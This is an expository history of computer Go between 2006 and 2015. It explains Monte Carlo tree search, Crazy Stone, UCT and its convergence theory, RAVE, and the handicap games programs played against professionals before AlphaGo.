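# Computer Go from 2006 to 2015: Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo

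## Why did computers play Go so badly before 2006?

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China about 3,000 years ago. Go programs remained weak for decades. In 1997, when IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the best Go program needed a head start of eleven stones to beat young trainees. From 2006, a new method called Monte Carlo tree search raised Go programs to the level of strong amateurs within a few years, and in October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional on equal terms.

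### Rules, ranks and handicaps

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid. The full board has 19×19 intersections, but learners and programmers often use a 9×9 board. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a lone stone in either eye would have no liberties. Another rule stops the players from repeating a position endlessly.

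The game ends when both players pass. Under the version of the rules in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), each player then scores one point for every empty intersection under their sole control (their territory) and one for every captured stone. White also receives komi, a bonus of typically 7.5 points, because Black moved first. People usually stop long before they have settled every point by force, a habit that caused programmers a great deal of trouble. For example, a stone stranded deep inside enemy territory counts as dead without being captured, because both players can see that it could be.

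Amateur Go players rise from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Each amateur rank of difference between two players corresponds to one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before play starts, so a 3-kyu player takes four stones against a 2-dan. Handicaps make it possible to measure a program that would lose every even game, by finding the number of stones at which it starts to win.

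### Why the chess method failed

A chess program of Deep Blue's generation searches a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some fixed depth. A formula called the evaluation function scores each position at the bottom of the tree. The program then works back up, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. This is called minimax search. Alpha-beta pruning makes it faster without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of +1, and the first reply it examines to a second move brings the score down to −3. It can skip the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. Programs of this kind had overtaken the best humans in checkers and Othello as well as chess.

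The usual explanation for computers' poor play is the size of the game. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a typical game length of 300 turns, compared with 57. Looking four moves ahead without pruning means examining about 1.9 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The full Go board has about 2×10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, a number Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*, while chess has an estimated 10⁴⁷.

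Size alone cannot explain why the programs were weak, because they also played badly on the small 9×9 board. *Computer Go* (2001), a survey by the French programmers Bouzy and Cazenave, gives estimates of about 10⁴⁰ positions for 9×9 Go and 10⁵⁰ for chess, and 9×9 Go has a smaller game tree too. If size were what mattered, computers should have mastered 9×9 Go before chess, but the programs were still far below good human players. Researchers had already solved go-moku, or five in a row, on a 15×15 board, which has around 10¹⁰⁰ positions. Rémi Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) made the same point about 9×9 Go and added that it has a similar number of legal moves per turn to chess.

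Bouzy and Cazenave blamed the evaluation function for computers' weakness at 9×9 Go. They considered and rejected the explanation that far fewer people had worked on 9×9 Go than on chess. The best support for their view is the difficulty of writing such a function.

In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a decent estimate of who is ahead. In Go the stones are all alike, and a player who is ahead in territory has often accepted a weaker position elsewhere to get it. A simple formula gives Black a point for each black stone and each empty intersection with only black neighbours, does the same for White, and subtracts. This works perfectly once the players have filled in the board until nothing is in dispute. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated that people stop after about 60 moves on a 9×9 board, but the count becomes reliable only after about 160. On 19×19 the figures are 250 and 720,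 and no search tree comes near that depth.

A formula that scores a position before the end of the game must decide which stones belong together, count their eyes, and judge whether each group is alive or dead, as human players do when they agree to stop. Bouzy's program Indigo needed small tree searches inside the evaluation function to establish which stones were connected. This is slow, and a single mistake about a large group gives all its points to the wrong side. In *Counting the Score*, Martin Müller described another problem from his work on the program Explorer. Many good moves in Go, such as one that repairs a hidden weakness, add nothing to the territory count or even seem to reduce it. A function that counts only territory misses these moves, and in his experience the resulting program played greedily and overreached.

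It was also hard to decide when to stop searching. A chess program can search through a series of captures until the position is quiet, then apply its formula. As Coulom noted, most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available, so a program seldom reaches a good point to apply its formula. Deeper search does not make up for a poor formula, because minimax tends to choose moves that lead to positions the formula overrates.

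Many early programmers therefore gave up on scoring the whole board. According to Müller, their programs chose moves using hand-written rules that proposed a few candidates and estimated the value of each directly. Later programs added pattern libraries and quick local searches to check whether a particular group could escape capture. Each improvement required someone to write and test more Go knowledge by hand.

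### The Ing Prize

How strong did this make them? The best record comes from the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which sponsored a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program went on to play three young humans, usually trainee professionals of roughly amateur 6-dan strength, and took a further prize if it won two of the three games. Nick Wedd's list of human–computer matches at computer-go.info has the results:

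| Handicap | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 15 stones | 150,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 13 stones | 200,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 11 stones | 250,000 | HandTalk, 1997 |
| 9 stones | 400,000 | never won |

The handicaps continued down to an even match, which was worth 40 million Taiwanese dollars, or well over a million US dollars at the time. No program came close to winning it. Three different programs tried for the nine-stone prize in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and lost all nine games between them.

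The opponents varied a good deal, so the gain of six stones in six years may not reflect steady progress. Wedd's table lists the 1991 players as young 5-dans and those of 1995 as youth champions aged nine and ten. If the 6-dan figure is accurate, a program that needs eleven stones is about 6 kyu, the level of a middling club player. HandTalk did better at another event in Japan, where it earned a 3-kyu diploma.

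These ranks held only against people who did not know the program. Wedd warns that someone who plays the same program persistently can improve their results against it by nine stones or more. In his example, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games looking for weaknesses, gave a program 20 stones in 1998 and won. Wedd's commentary names that program as HandTalk, but his table lists it as Go++ and has HandTalk losing to Gailly at 17 stones. If a 5-kyu can beat HandTalk after giving it 17 stones, its rank is about 22 kyu, barely better than a beginner's. Gailly was using the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the prize, but that can hardly account for a gap of sixteen ranks. That same year Müller, a 5-dan, beat The Many Faces of Go, another leading program, after giving it 29 stones.

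Hand-written rules tend to produce the same mistake in the same situation, and a player who has found one can set it up again. Handicap results from this period therefore depend as much on the opponent's preparation as on the program.

### Playing at random

A quite different approach already existed, but few people took it seriously. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at a Max Planck Institute in Munich, proposed doing without an evaluation function. His program Gobble finished the game from the current position with nearly random moves, counted the score, and repeated this many times. Each of these quick random games is called a playout. The only Go knowledge in a playout, beyond the rules, was a ban on players filling their own eyes. Without that ban, no group would ever be safe and the games would never end.

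Playouts are attractive because the simple count is correct only at the very end of a game, which is too far ahead for any search tree to reach. A playout gets there quickly because it follows a single line of moves and ignores all the other branches.

The program chooses a move by running a batch of playouts after each candidate and comparing the results. *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (Coulom, 2009) gives an example with three candidates and ten playouts each. The first wins nine, the second three and the third four, so the program plays the first. Some early programs compared average final scores instead of wins.

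Ten playouts are far too few in practice. If a move wins a fraction p of its playouts in the long run, the fraction observed in N playouts has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N). For p near one half, this is about 1/(2√N), so a margin of two standard deviations, which covers the true value about 95 per cent of the time, is about 1/√N. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a talk by Coulom (2007), gives this as a rule of thumb. A margin of 0.01, enough to tell a 52 per cent move from a 50 per cent one with some confidence, requires 10,000 playouts. Halving that margin would require four times as many.

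Those 10,000 playouts evaluate only one candidate move. An empty 9×9 board has 81 candidates, so choosing a single move takes 810,000 playouts. The full board requires 3.6 million, which would take twelve minutes at the 5,000 playouts per second that Coulom quoted in 2009. Brügmann had also calculated that 10,000 were needed, based on a precision of one point when scores vary by about 100. His 1993 PC could play only a few hundred games per decision. To learn more from each game, Gobble counted each playout's result toward every move that occurred in it, not just the first. Later programs revived this shortcut in a different form as RAVE.

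Even so, Gobble reached about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board, which is stronger than a human who has played a few games (30 to 35 kyu). This was remarkable for a program that knew almost nothing about Go, but Gobble was still very weak, and the idea went unused for most of the decade.

Around 2000, Bruno Bouzy, Tristan Cazenave and Bernard Helmstetter, working in Paris, took up the Monte Carlo approach again. In *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, Bouzy and Helmstetter tested two programs, Olga and Oleg, on computers fast enough for 7,000 to 10,000 small-board playouts a second. On a 9×9 board, both programs played about as well as Indigo, into which Bouzy had put years of Go knowledge, but they lost to GNU Go, a free traditional program, by more than thirty points a game. On the full board, Oleg lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points, taking about three hours per game.

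Speed was only part of the problem, because playouts average over random replies and a real opponent does not reply at random. Suppose Black makes a threat and White has 50 possible answers, of which one refutes it and the other 49 lose. Random play finds the refutation once in 50 times, so the threat wins 98 per cent of its playouts. It therefore ranks above a sound move that wins 60 per cent, even though it fails every time against a competent player. More playouts do not help, because they only measure the misleading 98 per cent more precisely. Brügmann saw this effect in Gobble's games, which were full of pointless threats to capture stones that any opponent would save.

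The natural remedy is to look one move further ahead, by running separate playouts for each of White's replies and judging Black's move by the reply that is worst for Black. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this with both their programs, Olga and Oleg, and found that each became weaker by a little over two points a game. Olga's result is hard to interpret because the deeper version was so slow that it needed Brügmann's shortcut, which itself weakened it somewhat. But Oleg already used the shortcut, and looking further ahead didn't help it either.

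Their explanation was statistical. If eleven replies are equally good and each estimate is off by some random amount, the best-looking reply will on average appear 1.58 standard deviations better than it is, because it had the luckiest playouts. A program that always relies on the best-looking reply's estimate is therefore too pessimistic about its own moves, especially when there are many replies and few playouts for each. To find the one refutation among 50 replies, it would need to run far more playouts on the few that mattered. In 2006, Coulom found a way for his program Crazy Stone to identify those replies during the search.

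## How did Crazy Stone and UCT turn random games into good moves?

Two designs published in 2006 made it possible to allocate playouts as the search ran. Coulom built Crazy Stone in Lille, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári devised UCT at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest. Both are forms of Monte Carlo tree search with the same basic cycle, but they choose moves and combine results differently.

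### One cycle of the search

The program keeps a tree of positions in memory. The root is the current position and each branch is a move. Each position has a record of how many playouts have passed through it and how they turned out. At first the tree contains only the root. The program then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Select: starting at the root, it uses the records to pick a move, then a reply, then an answer to the reply, until it leaves the tree.
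2. Expand: it adds the new position it has reached to the tree.
3. Play out: it runs one playout from there.
4. Back up: it adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.

Each cycle updates the records that the next one uses. Moves that have done well receive more playouts, so the tree grows deeper beneath them than elsewhere. The program can also stop at any moment, because every playout updates the root immediately. Coulom pointed out that Bouzy's earlier tree search for 9×9 Go produced new information only after finishing a whole extra level.

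### Crazy Stone

Crazy Stone never rules a move out. It gives each move a share of the playouts based on the probability that it is better than the current best move. Bouzy's earlier method saved playouts by permanently discarding moves that looked bad, which Coulom considered dangerous inside a tree. A move can look bad at first because its value depends on a strong follow-up that random play rarely finds, and its results improve only when the tree has grown deep enough to include that follow-up.

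Let μ₀ be the estimated value of the best-looking move and μᵢ the estimated value of move i. These are in points, since Crazy Stone averaged final scores, not wins. Let σ₀ and σᵢ be the uncertainties of the two estimates. The program selects move i with probability proportional to

exp(−2.4(μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²))) + εᵢ

Ignoring εᵢ, the best-looking move has a weight of 1. If both uncertainties are 2 points, a move 2 points behind has a weight of 0.30 and a move 5 points behind has a weight of 0.05. Once more playouts have reduced the uncertainties to 1 point, the weight of the move 2 points behind falls to 0.09.

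The small constant εᵢ keeps the weight from reaching zero. Coulom set it by trial and error after studying Crazy Stone's tactical mistakes. It is larger for a move that puts an enemy group in atari (leaves it a single liberty), because the value of such a threat often depends on the next move.

The formula applies only after a position has had 81 visits, one for each point on the 9×9 board. Until then the program chooses moves there as it does in a playout. Crazy Stone weighted the random moves in its playouts, so a move that captured stones or saved the player's own stones from capture was usually thousands of times more likely than an ordinary one. Coulom picked these weights arbitrarily and did not try others. Even with this extra computation, the program ran about 17,000 playouts a second from an empty 9×9 board.

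The program also has to combine the results of many moves into one value for the position they were played from. The average of all the playouts is too low, because it includes playouts of bad moves. The value of the best-looking move is too high when there are few playouts, because that move may look best partly by luck, an effect Bouzy and Helmstetter had identified.

Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself. He compared each method's value after a given number of playouts with a more reliable value after twice as many. The table gives the mean error in points.

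| Playouts | Average | Maximum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 |
| 2,048 | −3.15 | +5.37 | +0.77 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +0.32 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 |

At 128 playouts, taking the maximum overrates the position by 37 points, nearly half the board. Most positions in a tree get at most a few hundred playouts, so this error is serious.

Coulom's solution, which he called Mix, shifts gradually from the average towards the value of the most-visited move. If the best-looking move is also the most visited and has had 50 playouts, its value counts for 24 per cent of the result and the overall average for the rest. When it has had 5,000 of the position's 6,000 playouts, its value counts for 87 per cent. The comparison favours Mix somewhat, because the "more reliable" value was calculated with Mix, but this doesn't explain the size of the other two methods'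 errors at 128 playouts.

In 100-game matches on the 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won 61 per cent against Bouzy's Indigo while using less thinking time. Against GNU Go, which used about 22 seconds a game, it won 25 per cent with 4 minutes a game, 32 per cent with 8 and 36 per cent with 16. Coulom's paper labels its margins of 4 to 5 percentage points as 95 per cent intervals, but for 100 games they are one standard error, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. The win over Indigo is still convincing. The improvement from 25 to 36 per cent is 1.7 standard errors, so these matches alone are weak evidence that more time helped.

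Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go tended to come from long forced sequences, such as ladders, in which one side chases a group across the board by repeatedly putting it in atari. Coulom attributed its wins to a better grasp of the whole position. Crazy Stone scored the whole board at the end of each playout, which may help explain this surprising strength in a program with almost no Go knowledge.

In 2006 Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the Computer Olympiad in Turin, scoring 17 out of 20 against ten other programs, according to Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone* page. On the full 19×19 board at the same event, it scored 2 out of 10. Coulom had already written that searching one tree for the whole game "does not seem reasonable" at that size, and had suggested searching for tactical goals instead.

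### UCT

Coulom had also considered the theory of multi-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must keep deciding which one to play. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying them all equally wastes money.

Coulom saw two differences between the bandit problem and searching a game tree. A slot machine's average payout stays fixed, while a move's average result changes as the tree below it grows. Every bad choice also costs the gambler money, whereas a Go program can try any number of bad moves during the search if it plays a good one at the end. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári nevertheless treated every position in the tree as its own bandit problem, and tried to prove that the search would still settle on the best move despite the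 changing payouts.

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position it selects the move with the highest value of

Wᵢ/Nᵢ + c√(ln t / Nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of playouts that began with move i from that position, Wᵢ is the number of those that the player to move won, and t is the total number of playouts for all moves. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves that have had few playouts, and the constant c sets its size. Unlike Crazy Stone's rule, which involves chance, this one always makes the same choice from the same records.

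Suppose a position has had 100 playouts, divided among three moves:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.60 |

With c = 1 the program tries C next, although C has the worst win rate, because ten playouts are too few to judge it. If C keeps winning 40 per cent of its playouts, it gets about ten more before its score drops below B's. With c = 0.3 the program continues with A. A move's bonus shrinks each time the program tries it and grows slowly while the program tries others, so the program eventually returns to every move.

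The bonus comes from UCB1, a bandit rule in which c is √2. With this value, if a machine's average payout is fixed, the probability that the true average exceeds the score is at most 1/t⁴.

UCT backs up plain averages. Coulom had found that these were too low, but the error shrinks as the best move takes a growing share of the playouts. In the earlier example, a threat outscored a sound move in random playouts because only one of 50 replies refuted it. Once those replies are in the tree, UCT selects among them by White's win rate and soon concentrates on the refutation. With c = 1, Black's win rate falls from 98 per cent to 49 after 500 playouts through the threat. The sound move wins 60 per cent, so the program turns to it. If the program continued with the threat for 10,000 playouts, Black's win rate there would be about 4 per cent.

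In a November 2007 talk, Coulom presented Crazy Stone with UCT's selection rule and average backup instead of his own formulas.

### What Kocsis and Szepesvári proved and tested

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers decision problems with a fixed number of steps, D, and rewards between 0 and 1. If the bonus is multiplied by D, the average error of the estimated value at the root after n playouts is of order (log n)/n, and the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/n. The argument works up the tree by showing that if the results at one level settle down fast enough, so do the results at the level above. They left out most of the proofs for lack of space.

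Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees and a sailing problem, not on Go. In the game trees, every move had a hidden number and the sum along the path decided the winner, a rough model of games decided by counting. With b moves per turn and D turns, UCT needed on the order of b^(D/2) playouts to find the right move, about as many as alpha-beta search. For two moves per turn and 20 turns, that is roughly a thousand playouts in a tree with a million endings. Plain Monte Carlo without a tree levelled off at a significant error rate. The sailing problem was to find a boat's shortest route across a grid in changing wind, and UCT needed far fewer samples than two rival methods.

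These tests give only indirect support to the theorem. For the game trees, the authors changed the bonus to vary with depth. For the boat, they multiplied it by 10 as a rule of thumb, and they noted that the theorem did not cover this kind of problem. The growth rate would not help much in Go either, because with 200 moves per turn and 300 turns, b^(D/2) is about 10³⁴⁵.

### How slow can it be?

The theorem describes what happens eventually, which may take a very long time. Coquelin and Munos built a tree that shows this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). At each of D steps, the player either stops and takes a guaranteed reward or continues. The reward for stopping is (D−1)/D at the first step, (D−2)/D at the second, and so on down, while continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. With 20 steps, the rewards for stopping are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on. Continuing looks worse than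 stopping at every step until the search has reached the end once.

To reach the end, the search must repeatedly choose the option that looks worse by at least 1/D, and only the bonus can make up the difference. With UCB1's constant, an option with N visits gets a large enough bonus only when the position above it has had at least exp(N/(2D²)) visits. Each position further up needs exponentially more visits than the one below it, so the time to reach the end is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

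*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected a mistake in the original proof and showed that the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors has the same weakness in a milder form, with two nested exponentials. Working through the paper's inequalities gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ playouts for a chain of 20 moves, although the whole tree has only about a million leaves and a simple search of it would find the reward almost at once. (The printed figure is 10²⁰⁰, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms in a formula that calls for base 2.)

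Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a different fault: the 2006 proof is incorrect as stated because it relies on an independence condition that does not hold in a growing tree. A logarithmic bonus is safe only if large deviations from the expected results are exponentially rare, which is unlikely even for a single bandit with fixed payouts. They replaced the bonus with one proportional to t^(1/4)/√Nᵢ and proved that the search then converges in a one-player setting with discounted rewards. Their bonus for a move with 100 of 10,000 playouts is 1.0, ignoring constants, compared with 0.30 for the logarithmic one.

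This restores the guarantee but does not make the search fast. Coquelin and Munos had already considered a bonus of exactly this form, and Orseau and Munos proved that a search using it can also take doubly exponential time on the chain. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a much larger bonus that avoids this problem. With that bonus, however, the program spends a very long time sampling all moves almost equally, even when one branch contains only wins and the other only losses. It would therefore lose the selectivity that made tree search useful.

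### Why it worked in Go

Early results are misleading at every level of the chain, but in Go they are usually informative, because stones mostly stay where they are and a player who is ahead on territory stays ahead in most continuations, even clumsy ones. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári co-wrote, acknowledges that UCT may take very long to converge and suggests that it does best when the endings within a large part of the tree have similar results. The average of a few hundred playouts is then a fair guide to what a deeper search would find.

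*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) examined how UCT handles shallow traps in chess. A position contains a shallow trap if one bad move gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. About 12 per cent of positions taken 47 half-moves into grandmaster games had one. UCT recognised traps three moves deep but usually missed those of five or more. In one case it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, when the correct value of the losing move was −1. UCT still missed traps when it searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, because most of its search went far deeper than the trap.

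Ramanujan and colleagues argued that such sudden endings are very unlikely in Go, where the total territory decides the game. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Crazy Stone's losses in ladders suggest that Go also has traps. The difference may be that a player who falls into a trap usually loses a group of stones in Go but is checkmated in chess.

Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, considered the contribution of UCT's formula secondary, because every successful program they examined combined it with other ways of estimating moves. They also thought the worst-case results were mostly of theoretical interest, since the search improves its estimates from the first playout. The best evidence that the formula was secondary comes from MoGo, a leading Go program in the years after UCT appeared. Once MoGo had one of these additional estimates, it played best with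 c = 0, which means no bonus. Crazy Stone had won its gold medal with a different formula. The successful programs shared the cycle itself, which used the results of earlier playouts to direct each new one.

The cycle alone was not enough for the full board. In his 2007 talk, Coulom put the plain tree search at about 10 kyu on 9×9 on KGS, an internet Go server that ranks programs by their games against people. On 19×19 it was about 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, which he attributed to "too many moves". Plain UCT tries every move in a position once before comparing them. An empty 9×9 board has 6,480 pairs of first move and reply, which take less than half a second to try at 17,000 playouts a second. The full board has 129,960, which take 26 seconds at 5,000 a second, and a single playout of each gives almost no information about which is best.

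## How close did the programs come to professional strength?

By 2012 the best programs were about four handicap stones weaker than top professionals, and the gap was about the same in 2015. To get that far, programmers had to make the search work on the full board, where plain UCT had too many moves to try.

### Getting more from each playout

Much of the early progress came from MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, which Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and colleagues wrote in Paris. In its playouts, the program first tried to save any stones that had just been put in atari. If there was nothing to save, it checked the eight points around the last move and played on one that matched a small pattern, such as a move that cuts two enemy groups apart. If no pattern matched, it captured stones if it could and otherwise moved at random. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations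 for Monte-Carlo Go* reports that these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41 to 80 per cent on the 9×9 board, with 70,000 playouts per move.

The patterns helped mainly because MoGo applied them next to the last move, so it tended to answer threats. When it looked for the same patterns all over the board, its estimates became less accurate. Better moves in the playouts do not always make a better program. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud explain in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that it matters more for the playouts to favour neither side.

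RAVE (rapid action value estimation) applies Brügmann's shortcut from Gobble at each position in the search tree, so a move's estimated value also reflects playouts in which the same player made that move later. A player makes almost half of all possible moves during a playout, so one playout on the full board gives some information about more than 150 moves.

This information is often misleading, because a move that works now may be useless twenty turns later. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, therefore blended it with the ordinary win rate. If Q is a move's ordinary win rate and R is its RAVE win rate, its score is

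(1 − β)Q + βR, where β = √(k / (3N + k))

N is the number of playouts through the position, and k controls how quickly RAVE loses its influence. With k = 1,000, R has 88 per cent of the weight after 100 playouts, half after 1,000 and 18 per cent after 10,000. RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent, depending on k, in 9×9 matches of 2,300 games with 3,000 playouts per move. The win rate rose to 69 per cent when MoGo also used values learned from self-play as the starting values for moves in each new position.

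Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, used human games to guide search on the full board. The method treats each move played as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves. It represents each move as a team of features, such as the shape of the stones around it, and calculates an Elo rating for every feature. In a new position, the ratings give a probability for each legal move. Using only 652 games, the method correctly predicted 34.9 per cent of moves. Crazy Stone began its search of each position with the most likely moves and added others as playouts accumulated. This brought it level with the strongest traditional programs on the full board.

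### Computing power

Unlike the traditional programs, the new ones also made good use of faster computers. Gelly and Silver found that each doubling of MoGo's computation added about 100 Elo on the 13×13 board, enough to win 64 per cent of games against the slower version. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reviewed experiments with MoGo and two other programs and found similar gains, which shrank with each doubling.

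On the full board, the gain from doubling MoGo's playouts fell steeply as the number of playouts rose. In tests reported by Couëtoux and colleagues, a version with 2,000 playouts per move won 90.5 per cent of its games against one with 1,000, a difference of about 390 Elo. Doubling from 256,000 playouts gave a win rate of 58.5 per cent, or about 60 Elo.

Adding processors helped less than making a single processor faster. Four processors gave MoGo about 100 Elo, although sharing the work perfectly would have been equivalent to doubling the speed of one processor twice. Playouts that run at the same time cannot use one another's results, so a parallel search usually plays worse than a serial one with the same number of playouts, as *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* notes.

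### The handicap games

MoGo first beat a professional, Kim Myungwan, on a full board in August 2008, running on a supercomputer with at least 800 cores. It received nine stones, the handicap at which earlier programs had failed in the Ing Prize. Six weeks later Kim gave it seven stones and won twice. In one of those games, MoGo chased a group from move 39 to move 73 in a ladder that could not work because the group had an extra liberty.

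Crazy Stone needed much less hardware. On eight-core machines, it beat Kaori Aoba, a professional ranked below Kim, with a handicap of eight stones in September and seven in December. Coulom noted in *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup* that the December game was the first in which a program beat a professional with so small a handicap.

The UEC Cup, held yearly at the University of Electro-Communications in Chofu, Tokyo, was the largest tournament for programs on the full board. From 2013, its top two programs went on to play a professional in the Densei-sen, or "electronic holy war", which the university ran with the Nihon Ki-in, a Japanese professional Go association. Each side had 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move.

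The table gives the best-known handicap games. The last six are from the Densei-sen.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 | Won |
| 4 September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 | Won |
| 14 December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Won |
| 17 March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 | Won by 11 points |
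| 17 March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 20 points |
| 20 March 2013 | Zen | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Lost |
| 20 March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 2.5 points |
| 21 March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 2.5 points |
| 21 March 2014 | Zen | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Lost |
| 17 March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | Won |
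| 17 March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | Lost |

Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, which ran on a cluster of four PCs when it played Takemiya. Lim Jae-bum wrote the Korean program DolBaram.

Sources disagree about two of these results. A newspaper report translated by Cook (2013) gives Crazy Stone's margin over Ishida as 3.5 points, the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2013* (2013) gives 3, and the game record in *Densei matches* gives 2.5. The last two figures agree if Crazy Stone was three points ahead on the board and gave half a point of komi, as it did against Yoda a year later. The game record shows that Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three stones. Power (2015), in *The Power Report*, names Zen instead, but Power also reports that Zen had gone out of the UEC Cup in the quarter-finals.

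### What the wins are worth

The winning margins show little about the programs' strength. Müller (2014) points out that Crazy Stone was ten points ahead of Yoda on the board with only three small moves left to play. It then lost seven of those points by playing inside its own territory. Programs of this kind choose moves to maximise their chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a program that is safely ahead will give points away.

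This way of playing suits handicap games, where the program only has to keep a large initial lead. Ishida, nicknamed "the computer" for his exact counting and endgame play, was struck by his opponents' calm. The American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) made a similar observation about Zen, which had won partly by avoiding fights. It asked whether programs would keep improving as smaller handicaps forced them to take more risks. If they did not, a program that could win with four stones might be further from winning an even game than the size of the handicap would suggest.

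The opponents usually had little chance to learn how the programs played. In the Densei-sen, for example, the professional played each program only once. At an event in Taiwan in February 2009, MoGo beat Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan professional, with a seven-stone head start. Lists of computer successes include this game, but Chou won the other three games of the match. According to computer-go.info, every human at the event who both won and lost against MoGo lost the first game and won the rest. The randomness in the new programs made it harder to lead them into the same mistake twice, as Gailly had done with HandTalk, but people could still adapt to them.

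Famous wins are also a biased sample. The full list on computer-go.info has 17 games between March 2012 and September 2015 in which Zen or Crazy Stone played a professional with a four-stone handicap. This count excludes a 2013 event where it is unclear which program played. The programs won nine and lost eight, which suggests four stones was about the right handicap, but with so few games the true win rate could be from about 29 to 77 per cent. The programs won six of the eight games in 2012 and three of the nine after that. Chance and different opponents could easily explain the drop, but there is no sign of improvement.

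Not all of the opponents were at their peak. Ishida was 64 and had last won the Honinbo, a major Japanese title, in 1975. The programs were probably more than four stones weaker than the reigning champions.

### How fast were they improving?

Ranks on KGS are better evidence of the trend, because they depend on many games against many people. In 2007 MoGo reached 2 kyu on the full board, while the best traditional programs were 5 or 6 kyu. Grace found that Zen's rank rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. Zen was 5 dan when it beat Takemiya and held a stable 6 dan in November 2013, seven ranks above MoGo's 2 kyu about six years earlier.

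Some of that gain came from faster computers. Programmers could choose their machines, and often used more powerful ones for important events. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for around half of the progress in computer Go. The handicap games are not enough to separate the effects of hardware and software, because the machines ranged from ordinary PCs to supercomputers and the opponents also changed.

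There is little evidence that the programs grew stronger after 2013. Power put Zen at 5 or 6 dan in March 2015, no higher than 16 months earlier. The smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a professional fell from nine stones in August 2008 to four in March 2012, and was still four in September 2015. Computer-go.info lists only two games before October 2015 in which a professional gave a program three stones. The programs lost both, Crazy Stone to Cho and Zen to Miori Shimosaka, a 2-dan professional.

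### Even games

Games without a handicap measure the gap between programs and professionals more directly. On the 9×9 board, the gap was small. MoGo beat a professional in an even blitz game in 2007, and in 2009 Fuego, another program, beat Chou. Couëtoux and colleagues judged that by the end of 2013 programs were as strong as the top human players at this size, although Zen had lost six games in a row to three professionals in November 2012. On a 7×7 board, MoGo won all 20 of its games against professionals in 2011, using a very large library of openings.

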